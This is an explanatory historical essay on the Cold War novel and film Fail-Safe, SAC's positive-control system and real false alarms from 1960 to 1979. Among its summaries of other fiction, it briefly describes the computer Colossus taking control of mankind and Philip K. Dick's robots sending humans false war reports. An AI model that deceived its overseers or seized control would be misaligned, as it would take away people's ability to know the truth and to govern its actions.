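The story takes place in 1967. Radar operators notice an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and SAC raises its alert. When the aircraft disappears from the screens, SAC raises the alert again and bombers head for their fail-safe points, which they may not pass without an order to attack. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner, so headquarters recalls the bombers.

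At the height of the alert, however, a condenser has blown unnoticed in a machine at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. The machine sends an attack signal to Group Six, a squadron of supersonic bombers under Colonel Grady. A red light comes on in a box in Grady's cockpit, and the box displays numbers that match the secret codes he and his copilot carry.

Grady tries to check the order with Omaha by radio, but Soviet jamming keeps him from hearing the answer. He concludes that an attack code and enemy jamming together can only mean war. Brians writes in *The Causes of Nuclear War*, a chapter of his study of nuclear war in fiction, that the jamming also caused the technical failure, while Time's summary attributes the failure to the condenser alone. In either version, Grady loses his best chance of discovering the mistake because of the jamming.

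Every attempt to correct the error then fails. The president sends fighters after the bombers, but the fighters run out of fuel over the Arctic Ocean. He telephones Khrushchev and offers to help shoot the bombers down, but the Soviets at first decline. Later an American general tells a Soviet marshal, truthfully, that one of the aircraft carries only decoys and should be ignored. The marshal suspects a trick and sends his defences after it. When the president speaks to Grady by radio, Grady ignores him because he was trained to expect Soviet impostors. One bomber gets through and destroys Moscow. To prevent a wider war, the president orders an American crew to destroy New York, where his wife is visiting.

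Brians thinks this bargain is the least persuasive part of the book and calls it a parody of Kahn's ideas about limited war. He finds the slide toward disaster more convincing, because the hostility between the two countries makes it hard for either to believe the other.

Most of the rules that defeat the president are sensible. If crews obeyed any voice that sounded like his, a Soviet mimic could turn back the whole force. The crews have prepared for an enemy trying to stop them, not for their own commander-in-chief doing so. In Lumet's film, the crew's relatives also plead with them. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)*, an essay on the two films, describes the obedient airmen as an extension of the faulty machinery.

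### The laws of probability

Burdick and Wheeler wrote in their introduction that the chance of accidental war "increases with the increasing complexity of the man-machine components" of the defence system. They called their story true in the sense that, although the accident might not happen as they described, "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur."

According to the Books.org entry for *Fail Safe*, Burdick repeated the claim to Norman Cousins of the *Saturday Review*, saying he believed such an accident was "inevitable under the present circumstances" and that every scientist he knew with direct knowledge of fail-safe was worried. Cousins thought the novel was about a war between man and his machines, in which people had gained power and lost control.

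The film puts more weight on speed, and its characters keep complaining that the machines work too fast for anyone to check them. Lumet had the sets built larger than life and explained in Columbia Pictures' publicity material, *Fail Safe* (1964), that "the machines are bigger than the people."

The argument from probability is correct as far as it goes. If the chance of an accidental war is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

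1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

which approaches certainty as *n* grows. But "ultimately" can be a very long time. With a yearly chance of 1 in 100, an accident becomes more likely than not after 69 years. With a chance of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 69,000 years, by which time the bombers will presumably have gone.

The result also depends on the yearly chance of an accident staying above some fixed level. If it starts at 1 in 100 and engineers halve it every year, the chance of an accident ever happening is less than 2 percent. So Burdick was wise to add "under the present circumstances", though that condition makes his claim a reason to change the circumstances rather than a prediction.

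The argument that complexity makes accidental war more likely is weaker than it looks, because some of the added parts are safeguards. A second, independent check that catches 99 false orders in 100 makes the system more complicated but a hundred times less likely to act on a false order. *Fail-Safe* cites "substantial agreement among experts" that an accidental war was possible, but experts who agree on that can still disagree enormously about how likely it is.

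### Silence means return

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, where designers assume that any device that can fail will fail, and arrange for the failure to do little or no harm. Time's *Fail Safe*, from the late 1950s, gives the example of the "dead man's throttle" on a train. The driver has to keep pressing a pedal or lever, so if he dies at the controls, the train stops.

SAC needed something similar because it was learning to launch its bombers quickly and on doubtful evidence. It had cut their reaction time from two hours to 15 minutes, and the fastest crews could be in the air seven minutes after the alarm. It was designing slip-on shoes to save the seconds crews spent tying their laces.

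Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, another part of the same article, describes how positive control worked:

1. Unidentified shapes appear on radar. SAC's commander or his deputy chooses one of scores of prepared war plans, and crews take off from some or all of about 70 bases.
2. Each crew flies towards its target through a fail-safe point that varies with the mission. Nobody on board knows whether this is a test.
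3. If a crew reaches the point without a coded order to go on, it turns round.
4. If an order does arrive, the crew checks it with its base, makes several cross-checks against decoys and waits for yet another order to confirm it. Only beyond the fail-safe point may it arm its weapons.
5. Until the bombs drop, headquarters can reverse the order and call the aircraft home.

A radio failure in peacetime therefore sends the bombers home unharmed. In wartime it would also send them home before they had attacked, and SAC had to accept that risk. Time reported that no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point in an emergency take-off caused by unidentified radar signals. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the system foolproof.

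### The rebuttals

When the novel appeared, Time attacked it as "not only a poor book but a cruel one" and compared the plot with the real procedure. Some of its objections undermine the novel much more than others.

| Link in the novel | Time's objection | Effect on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers gather in squadrons | They fly singly to separate points | An error might send one bomber instead of six |
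| A machine in Omaha sends the order | SAC has no such machine | Some other fault must produce the order |
| A box in the cockpit displays the code | Every pilot must receive a spoken order | The false order must come by voice |
| Jamming prevents the check, and Grady goes on | If communications fail, crews turn back | The accident ends here |

Time concluded that the novel had completely reversed the fail-safe principle. That is not quite fair. The novel's bombers also turn back unless they receive an attack code, so a dead radio would not have caused an attack. The trouble starts because the blown condenser sends a code. But the last objection is a good one, because under SAC's procedure a crew that could not confirm an order was supposed to go home. The jamming that pushes Grady on towards Moscow would have stopped a real crew.

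Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, expanded his review of the novel into a 27-page pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, his colleague Kenneth Stern wrote that Hook wanted to stop the novel from spreading the idea that an aircraft might start a war for lack of a safety precaution that American forces in fact had. Robert Brustein, who reviewed *Dr. Strangelove* for the magazine, replied that so trivial a piece of fiction did not deserve any kind of criticism.

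Hook (1964) answered that *Fail-Safe* had claimed to be sober truth, not fantasy, and had made a terrific impact on its readers. His argument was stronger than Brustein's, because Burdick plainly took the novel's claims seriously and so did the Air Force, although Brustein insisted that only Hook had.

Hook also thought the book was dangerous. He warned in the pamphlet that if hysteria about accidents led the United States to cut its defences, the Communists would become bolder and make fewer concessions in disarmament talks. Brustein quoted this passage in his reply to a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues, and mocked its chain of ifs. Hook's concern was a real one, since a country that disarms for fear of an accident may make a deliberate attack more likely. But a true warning could frighten the public as much as a false one, so the effect on Moscow doesn't show whether an accident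 could happen.

*The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes the film the Air Force prepared as its reply, *SAC Command Post*, a documentary that one of its photographic squadrons made in 1963 and 1964. The film shows the underground headquarters and the gold telephone that would relay the president's orders, and it explains positive control. Bomber and missile crews also had to act together, starting by authenticating the order.

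Burr found no evidence that anyone ever showed the film. He suggests that a documentary about SAC's readiness for nuclear war may have been unwelcome when President Johnson wanted calmer relations with Moscow. The official position did reach cinemas through the closing credit of Lumet's film, which Miller (2011) reproduces in *Trivia & Fun Facts About Fail Safe*. In it, the producers stress the Defense Department's stated view that rigidly enforced safeguards ensure that such events "cannot happen."

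### Could SAC call the bombers back?

The rebuttals were weakest on whether bombers could be recalled. Some needed as long as 12 hours to reach their targets, long enough for a government to discover a mistake and want them back. Time had assured its readers that the bombers could be recalled all the way to the target.

The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) reports that Ellsberg, who had helped draft the war plans, claimed neither the president nor senior commanders could recall bombers that had gone beyond their control line. Crews had instructions to disregard any stand-down order they could not authenticate. One reason officers gave Ellsberg for the lack of a stop code was that the Soviet Union might discover it and use it to turn back the whole force. He was dumbstruck to hear the same explanation in the film *Dr. Strangelove* in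 1964.

Blair told The Diplomat that codes for ending an attack and recalling crews existed for much of the 1960s and later. He remembered checking such codes for signs of tampering when crews changed over. He allowed that Ellsberg might be right about the late 1950s, when Time reported the opposite. Blair served in the early 1970s, so his experience can't show what was possible in 1962.

A stop code would have solved Grady's problem, because he would not have had to judge whether the voice on the radio was really the president's. But it would not have helped with missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. By 1967, when the novel takes place, missiles made up much of the American force. Every check on them had to happen before launch, in the few minutes that York thought too short for a decision.

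### Faults that nobody foresaw

The critics showed that one particular accident could not happen as Burdick and Wheeler described it, but they did not show that no accident could happen. In *God and Golem*, published the same year as Lumet's film, Wiener explained the difference with a pump. If a pump has to break down, it should empty itself of water rather than explode under pressure, and an engineer who understands both possibilities can design it to do so. Wiener considered this technique "legitimate and useful" against a danger that people understand, but of very little value against one they have not recognised. He wrote that fail-safe devices might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but could not be sufficient.

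Positive control fits this description well. Its designers had planned for radio failure and enemy decoys. An order sent by mistake from the proper headquarters, in the proper form, would be harder to catch. The confirming order would help only if it came from someone who did not share the mistake, so it would not help if the same officer or equipment supplied both messages.

Burr's account of a 1958 test shows how such a mix-up might begin. Bombers on airborne alert received frequent routine messages, known as Foxtrot messages, that required no answer. The order committing a crew to combat was a Foxtrot message marked "no test", a variant of something crews heard all the time. Codes and authentication distinguished the two, so the account does not prove that a slip could have started a war.

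Separate faults, like false alarms from two sensors, coincide more often if one thing can cause them both. In an example based on the novel's procedure, with invented figures, bombers fly to their fail-safe points ten times a year, a false attack order goes out on one flight in 10,000, and jamming prevents crews from checking their orders on one flight in 100. If the two faults are independent, they occur together about once in 100,000 years. But Soviet commanders who see bombers approaching have good reason to jam the crews' radios. If they do so on half the flights, the two faults occur together about once in 2,000 years, which is 50 times as often, although no component is less reliable.

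In *Accidental War*, an early 1960s essay in the New Left Review, Goldstein and Miller argued that no control system could anticipate every form of aberrant behaviour. They worried more about the people who handled the weapons than about defects in the weapons themselves. They also expected the probability of accidental war to grow as fast as the numbers and destructive power of the weapons. This is an overstatement, because more weapons mean more chances for an accident only if the risk from each one stays the same, and a bigger bomb is not more likely to go off by mistake. They had better reason to doubt the military's assurance that precautions would always keep pace with new technology.

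Positive control also made another danger worse. If Soviet missiles destroyed Washington and SAC's headquarters before an order went out, the bombers would hear nothing and go home. American presidents guarded against this by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. According to The Diplomat, Eisenhower gave the air defences such authority in 1956 and approved wider instructions in 1959. Time was therefore wrong when it said, in its attack on the novel, that attack orders could go out only on the president's command, though the advance authority was secret. *SAC Command Post* also leaves out this authority.

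The same fear affected the locks. Most American nuclear weapons in the 1960s had no coded switch to prevent unauthorised use, so positive control was a rule that crews followed, not a physical restraint. The Air Force later fitted such locks to its land-based missiles. Blair says it kept the code set at eight zeros into the early 1970s, and that he had orders to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. He says this was because SAC worried more about a lock delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denies his account. If Blair is right, the Air Force deliberately defeated the safeguard, without any unforeseen fault.

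### Where other stories place the fault

Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, put the fault in a human commander in *Red Alert* (1958), published in Britain as *Two Hours to Doom*. An American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union because he believes its destruction is worth almost any sacrifice. He does not know about the Russians' secret doomsday device, and only a lucky accident prevents the end of the world. Positive control is little help here, because a commander with the right codes can make a false order look genuine. Brians finds the general's arguments disturbingly sensible if one accepts his premises. George and Stanley Kubrick, who was turning *Red Alert* into *Dr. Strangelove*, sued over the later *Fail-Safe* because its plot was so similar, and they settled out of court.

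In Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959), an unnamed enemy starts the war by accident, and the other country's machines, working correctly, continue it automatically. Better sensors would not have saved anyone, because the attack they detected would have been real. Someone would have had to ask whether the enemy intended it, since the machines respond without checking.

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the machine works too well. The president of a future North American state hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains and is glad to be rid of the burden. Charles Forbin, the expert in charge of the project, has doubts. The computer then takes control of mankind. This is close to Wiener's monkey's paw, since a ruler nobody can resist is one way of keeping the peace. If the programmer had asked only for an end to war, the machine would have done what he asked.

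John Brunner's *The Brink* (1959) comes closest to reversing the plot of *Fail-Safe*. A Russian rocket crashes near an American missile site, and bombers set out to retaliate. An officer realises that the rocket was a stray spacecraft and successfully recalls the bombers, but his superiors accuse him of treason. Brunner's officer has the time and the means to correct the mistake, so the danger is that anyone who does so may be punished.

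In "The Defenders" (1953), Philip K. Dick had already imagined people mistaking an invented war for a real one. The robots that are supposed to be fighting on the surface stopped long ago, but they send their human masters false reports to keep up the illusion. The American warning system later showed its operators imaginary attacks by accident, in 1962 and again in 1979.

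## False alarms from radars and communication lines, 1960 to 1967

In 1960, two years before the novel *Fail-Safe* appeared, the rising Moon set off the American missile warning system's highest alarm. In 1961 SAC briefly lost contact with the system, and in 1967 a solar storm disturbed its radars. In the novel, a blown condenser sends out an attack order. None of these real incidents did that, but they gave commanders bad information, or none, and left them to work out what had happened.

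### The Moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the BMEWS station at Thule, Greenland, had been in service for less than a week. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a classified study for the Air Defense Command, describes four antennas there, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They sent out radar pulses in two flat fans, one 3.5 degrees above the horizontal and the other 7 degrees. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path.

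A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second, so an echo from an object 3,000 km away returns after 0.02 seconds. An echo from the Moon, about 384,000 km away, takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches every echo to the latest pulse, it will calculate much too short a distance to the Moon.

Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 0.038 seconds (an invented figure):

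1. The Moon's echo returns 2.56 seconds after the pulse that caused it.
2. In that time the radar has sent 67 more pulses, the last of them at 2.546 seconds.
3. The echo arrives 0.014 seconds after that last pulse, and the computer matches the two.
4. The computed distance is 300,000 × 0.014 ÷ 2, or 2,100 km, which is plausible for a missile.

The Moon's size made the mistake possible. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object as far away as the Moon returns an echo nearly 50 million times weaker than it would at 2,500 nautical miles, the radar's estimated range. But the Moon is about 3,500 km across, which more than makes up for that loss.

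At NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs, the echoes set off alarm level five, the highest level at the time. The staff treated the alarm as false because the computer did not predict where any missiles would land. SAC also treated it as false, according to Wainstein and colleagues.

The timing was also odd for a missile, because the Moon reached the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one. At a distance of 2,000 km the two fans are only about 120 km apart, so a missile climbing at 2 km a second would cross that gap in about a minute and might already have landed after 20 minutes.

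Thule had opened without the tracking radars in the original plan. These radars could follow a single object and were partly meant to reduce false alarms. The Air Force left them out at first to keep the Thule and Alaska stations and the display centre within a spending limit of $822.7 million. Work on Thule's first tracking radar began in the same month as the Moon alarm.

Engineers soon found a way to keep the Moon's echoes out of the computer. The Air Force's 1957 requirement for BMEWS had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but apparently nobody had thought of the Moon. This was the kind of unrecognised danger against which Wiener thought fail-safe devices had little value. Other causes of false alarms, which Ray also describes, turned up over the following months:

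| Cause | What the radars reported | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | An object in the lower fan, then in the upper one | A change that kept its echoes out of the computer |
| Vehicles near the antennas | Threats in one fan only | Devices on the vehicles to suppress interference |
| Signal generators used in maintenance | Threats in one fan only | A rule to use them only in shielded rooms |
| Satellites and their fragments | Threats in both fans, at Thule and in Alaska | A modification in July 1961 |

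NORAD's staff could discount a threat that appeared in only one radar fan. The satellites were harder to discount because they appeared in both, as a missile would.

### How the story grew

Later writers made the Moon alarm sound much closer to war. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* reproduces a 1973 version in which aircraft scrambled, crews fuelled missiles and an officer recalled that "Fingers were definitely placed on buttons." That version also gives the radar's name as White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014) describes B-47 bomber crews scrambling at some bases. Neither official history mentions any of these actions.

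Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The official histories give no percentage, though the figure may be someone's interpretation of alarm level five. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, in Gulf News, reports that the radar "thrust Norad to its maximum alert level". This probably confuses an alarm on a display with the readiness of the forces.

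The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a meeting of the United Nations, and many accounts add that this reassured officers at NORAD. It would have been a sensible reason for doubt, but the official histories mention only the missing impact predictions. Ray, as an Air Force historian, might have wanted to make his service look calm, but he was writing for readers with security clearances and had less need to reassure the public.

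### Silence from Colorado Springs

On 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars. A newspaper report, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, describes how signals on a display board alarmed the duty officers. They told SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with the Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead.

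Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence officers had seen no Soviet preparations for a strike. SAC sent bombers to the runways. According to a widely copied account by Alan Phillips, reproduced in Muffett's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, the crews started their engines but had instructions to wait for further orders. Contact returned after just over four minutes.

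The officers had some reason to suspect an enemy. In May, according to Disaster-Wise, a small group of American radicals had dynamited three microwave towers in the western United States and interrupted SAC's alert network. Most analysts expected a Soviet attack to begin with sabotage.

Accounts of the cause differ. *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"* (Perkins, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, follows Schlosser in blaming a faulty AT&T switch. The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* blames an overheated motor at a relay station, and Disaster-Wise blames a telephone technician's error. All three place the fault at a single point in Colorado.

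Phillips also says that SAC lost contact with three radar stations, including Fylingdales in England. That must be wrong, because Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963.

Engineers had given Thule two lines to Colorado Springs to prevent such a failure. The first ran through an undersea cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The second, which had become fully operational only ten weeks before the failure, used radio signals scattered off the lower atmosphere to reach Baffin Island and Labrador, then commercial circuits. The two routes were separate for thousands of miles, but both ended in Colorado Springs. SAC got its BMEWS data only through NORAD, so the data still had to travel from Colorado to Nebraska. A single break on that last stretch could cut SAC off from both NORAD and the radars.

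### Common-cause failure

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One event disables several parts that the designers had expected to fail separately. If each of *n* lines has a chance *p* of failing in a given hour, and a relay station they share has a chance *s*, the chance of losing every line is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*^*n*.

Suppose SAC has three lines and each fails one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three will be down together one hour in a billion. But if they all run through a relay station that fails one hour in 10,000, SAC will lose all three about that often, and adding more lines through the same station will hardly help.

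An officer who does not know about the shared station will also misread the silence. Suppose a Soviet attack has a 1 in 10 million chance of beginning in a given hour and would certainly cut the lines. An officer who thinks the lines are independent compares 1 in 10 million with 1 in a billion and concludes that an attack is 100 times more likely than a breakdown. If he knows about the station, he compares 1 in 10 million with 1 in 10,000 and finds a breakdown 1,000 times more likely. Engineers had duplicated the lines to make the system more reliable, but because officers trusted the duplicates, an ordinary fault looked to them like an attack.

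SAC needed a source of information that did not pass through Colorado. According to Perkins's summary of Schlosser, it had one in the B-52 bombers on patrol near Thule, and it cancelled the alert when they reported no sign of an attack. The newspaper's report that the lines came back within minutes is consistent with this account, since both events could have helped to end the alert.

The patrols were also dangerous. In January 1968 a B-52 monitoring the Thule radar station caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over three square miles, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the station, SAC would have lost both the station and the aircraft that served as an independent check on it.

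### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 a single cause disturbed all three BMEWS stations, which could in principle have checked one another. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs what happened from scientific records and the memories of people involved.

A large group of sunspots produced a series of flares and a burst of radio noise, the strongest astronomers had yet recorded at 606 megahertz. BMEWS worked at 440 megahertz, which nobody was measuring that day, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was extremely strong at that frequency too. In late May the Sun barely sets in the far north. It was low in the sky and in view of all three stations, and the Thule radar was particularly well placed to receive the noise.

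A radar has to pick out a faint echo from background noise, and the solar burst made that noise much louder. An enemy could hide an attack the same way with a powerful transmitter, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of the warning radars as a possible act of war. They at first mistook the solar noise for jamming, perhaps because the Air Force had been preparing for it. After tests in 1961, the Air Force had installed noise monitors and jamming simulators at the BMEWS stations, and in 1963 it received $28 million for more permanent protection.

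The doubters were solar forecasters under Colonel C. K. Anderson. Their centre had started in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and by 1967 the Air Force had moved it into Cheyenne Mountain to be near NORAD's decision-makers. Observatories in New Mexico and Massachusetts were following the flares as they happened, and the forecasters used their reports to persuade senior officers that the Sun was probably to blame. Radar operators in the Second World War had also mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming, so the explanation was more than 20 years old.

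Crews prepared the bombers for takeoff, but none took off. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that no detailed accounts exist of what each base did, though some crews seem to have reached the runway.

The evidence for the solar storm is excellent because many observatories measured it, but the evidence for the alert is much weaker. Knipp and colleagues quote a 1995 Air Force presentation that mentions a "near incident" without describing it. Otherwise they rely on the recollections of some co-authors and on online tributes to Anderson after his death in 2015. UCAR announced the research under the headline *1967 solar storm nearly took U.S. to brink of war*, which is too confident for this evidence.

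Knipp and colleagues also argue that SAC might have been unable to recall its bombers, because the storm disrupted long-distance radio and crews had been trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. That is hard to reconcile with positive control, under which bombers turned back unless they received an order to proceed. But a launch could still have been dangerous. War in the Middle East was less than two weeks away, and the Soviet Union might have seen American bombers approaching while SAC struggled to recall them early.

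The Air Force responded by expanding its forecasting service. Within months it had a section to study the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere that affects long-distance radio, and by 1969 that section was making forecasts around the clock. Solar flares could still disrupt the radars. In July 2002 one caused a NORAD radar to report several nonexistent incoming objects, but forecasters had seen the flare and issued a warning.

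### What the public knew

On 30 December 1960, less than three months after the Moon alarm, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell described it in a letter to *The Guardian* headed "Mistaken Identity at Thule". Russell was a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. In a television debate in February 1960, the physicist Edward Teller had accused him of "very greatly exaggerating" the danger of nuclear war.

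Russell had a similar argument with John Fischer, the editor of *Harper's*, in June 1963. Fischer accused him of being misinformed, especially about the risk that fallible radar and short warning times could lead to an accidental war. Russell cited a 1960 report from the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that collected many examples of possible accidents. The report came out as a book in 1962, with an introduction by Russell.

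Perkins thinks that later disclosures have shown Russell's fears to be "wholly justified", and they do support what he said about radar. In less than a year, BMEWS had mistaken the Moon, passing vehicles, maintenance equipment and satellites for possible threats, probably more false alarms than Russell knew about. But the official histories give no sign that the Moon alarm brought anyone close to ordering an attack, so the disclosures don't settle how likely an accidental war was.

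The records that could have informed this argument stayed secret for decades. A 1975 history by Wainstein and colleagues explains why NORAD and SAC dismissed the Moon alarm, but the government did not release it until September 1992. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of them from a radar, also remained almost unknown for many years. In 2012 the National Security Archive wrote that it was not yet known whether significant incidents had followed in the later 1960s. Knipp and colleagues published their account of the solar storm in 2016.

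## Simulated attacks in the live warning system: 1962 and 1979

The false alarms caused by the Moon and the Sun had come from real signals reaching the radars. In October 1962 and November 1979, the American warning system reported missile attacks that were simulations created to test it.

### Why a warning system needs invented attacks

No duty officer had ever seen a nuclear attack, so officers had to practise on simulated ones. Engineers also had to simulate a thousand missiles to find out whether the software could handle that many at once.

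A simulated attack is most useful as a test when it closely resembles a real one. If the invented data enter near the sensors and pass through the same programs, lines and displays as real data, the test covers all of them. But then only a label, such as "exercise" on each message, distinguishes the invented data from real data. Every program has to pass the label on, and the program under test may drop it. Engineers can also run the test on a separate computer, but this costs money, and the computer has to be a faithful copy of the real one.

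According to GAO, one of two computers in the communications part of NORAD's 427M system processed live data while the other ran as a backup. A backup computer is convenient for testing because it has the right equipment and programs and is usually idle. But it can take over quickly only if it is connected to the live lines and displays, and simulated data may be able to travel over the same connections.

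NORAD also had to test an unfinished system, the 427M, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions. Programmers were still working on it after it came into use in 1979, and the Air Force did not expect it to reach its first official standard of readiness until November 1981, five years late. NORAD officials had recognised the danger of running tests on computers that were also in use for missile warning. They had asked for an auxiliary computer so that they could test in isolation but, according to the National Security Archive, were turned down for "lack of funds".

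### The missile from Cuba

When American officials learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, the main warning radars all faced north. The Air Force improvised a southern network, code-named Falling Leaves, from a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, and two converted stations further south. All three had direct lines to NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, but the two southern stations were unreliable and did not work fully throughout the crisis. On 26 October the Moorestown radar detected a missile that turned out to be an American Titan II on a test flight from Cape Canaveral out over the Atlantic.

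Two days later, Moorestown's operators told NORAD that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. They had been running a tape that simulated an attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* adds that a satellite appeared on their instruments at the same time. That would help explain the mistake, since the operators would have detected a real object during the simulation. In other accounts, the satellite caused a separate false alarm later that day, when a radar tracked it over Georgia. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined the false warnings of the crisis in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

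The operators soon discovered their error. Even if they had not, the lack of an explosion at Tampa at 9:02 would have shown that the alarm was false. A commander could wait a few minutes to find out whether a single missile was real, but he might lose most of his forces if he waited to confirm an attack by more than a thousand.

### Eight minutes in November 1979

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began with a test of new warning software at Cheyenne Mountain. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to simulate a Third World War on an off-line backup system, using hundreds of artificial messages reporting missile launches. Some of the simulation reached the live warning computers.

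The fullest contemporary account is a top-secret report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to Brzezinski for the president. Brown's report and a short chronology, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, give this sequence:

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | NORAD's displays show a mass missile attack, and its computers automatically send the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain |
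| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice that the warning does not match what they are receiving directly from the sensors |
| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD too |
| 3 minutes | The test data stop reaching the live system |
| Under 6 minutes | A threat assessment conference concludes that the attack is false |
| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its formal assessment that no attack is under way |

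The last two entries may describe the same decision timed by different clocks, or an agreement on the telephone followed by a formal statement.

The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to a later release from the National Security Archive, and Brown wrote that more than 200 of them supposedly came from submarines. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the pattern was that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. This made it harder to dismiss than the Moon alarm of 1960, which lacked predicted points of impact because it came from a radar fooled by the Moon rather than from a test scenario written to be complete.

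Officers therefore had to look for evidence outside the display. The warning satellites were working normally, and neither they nor the radars that watched for submarine missiles showed any launches. SAC and the Pentagon could check the satellite data themselves over direct lines.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this evidence was. Suppose a satellite misses one launch in ten. If a display shows a single missile and the satellite shows nothing, the odds that the missile is real fall only tenfold. If the display shows 1,400 missiles, the chance that the satellite has missed every one is 0.1 to the power of 1,400, which is effectively zero. However, the satellite or its link to the ground could have failed without anyone noticing. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, a blank satellite display cuts the odds of a real attack by at most about a thousandfold, however many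 missiles appear on the other screen. Officers therefore needed to know that the satellites and their transmission links were working, as well as that they showed nothing.

### What took off

Some of the response began before the conference reached its conclusion. NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in The Press' *Cable Briefs* (1979) gave the number as 12, from American and Canadian bases. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 747 from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without Carter or Brown.

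Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces themselves. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret about something other officials could easily check. The other version is still plausible, because SAC's duty officer had standing instructions at the time to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. It could also be a confusion with the alarms of June 1980, when the crews certainly did go to their aircraft. (The night-time telephone call to Brzezinski that often appears in accounts of November 1979 probably belongs to June 1980 too.)

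The conference stayed one level below the missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD in December, he asked why nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time. His hosts answered that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

### The story of the wrong tape

Newspapers reported the alarm within days and, relying on Pentagon briefings, explained that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape into the wrong computer. UPI (2019) repeated the story on the fortieth anniversary, writing that a lieutenant colonel had "accidentally punched a war games tape" into the warning system.

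The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Software simulating an attack was running on the 427M computers as part of a test, and it was "inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. A tape does seem to have been involved. The State Department told America's NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape, but that no operator had made an error. On this account, the tape was the right one for the test, but the system sent part of it to the wrong place.

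In late November the Pentagon's spokesman said that investigators had found the cause and that officials had acted "to make sure it can't happen again". Nearly four months later, NORAD's commander was less sure. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, Hartinger (1980) described the findings of a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents. The board, which ran its last test on 14 February 1980, had traced the trouble to a device called the Message Generator Recorder but could not reproduce the exact way the device had failed. Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

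The board found that simulated missiles could get into the live system by a route that four months of testing had failed to identify. This was less comforting than finding that an officer had been careless, because his commander could have retrained or replaced him.

UPI also describes a military computer network with authority to order preparations for war and launch bombers by itself. Hart and Goldwater's account of the warning chain contradicts this. Computers distributed the false warning automatically, but people decided how to respond.

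The incident was therefore unlike most of what the critics had feared. NORAD's computers had no victory criterion, compared no strategies and could not fire anything. The incident most resembled the fear that planners would mistake a model for the world, but those planners knew they were using a model, and the duty officers in 1979 did not know they were looking at one. For three minutes, the warning system showed a war game's Soviet attack on the United States as a real one. Players in RAND's political games could appeal to an umpire if a move seemed absurd, and the closest equivalent in November 1979 was a set of satellites and radars that had no part in the game.

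Mistaking a real attack for a test could have been just as serious as the reverse. An officer who has seen a simulated attack on his live display has reason to suspect that the next attack is also a test, and he would have very little time to find out if it were real.

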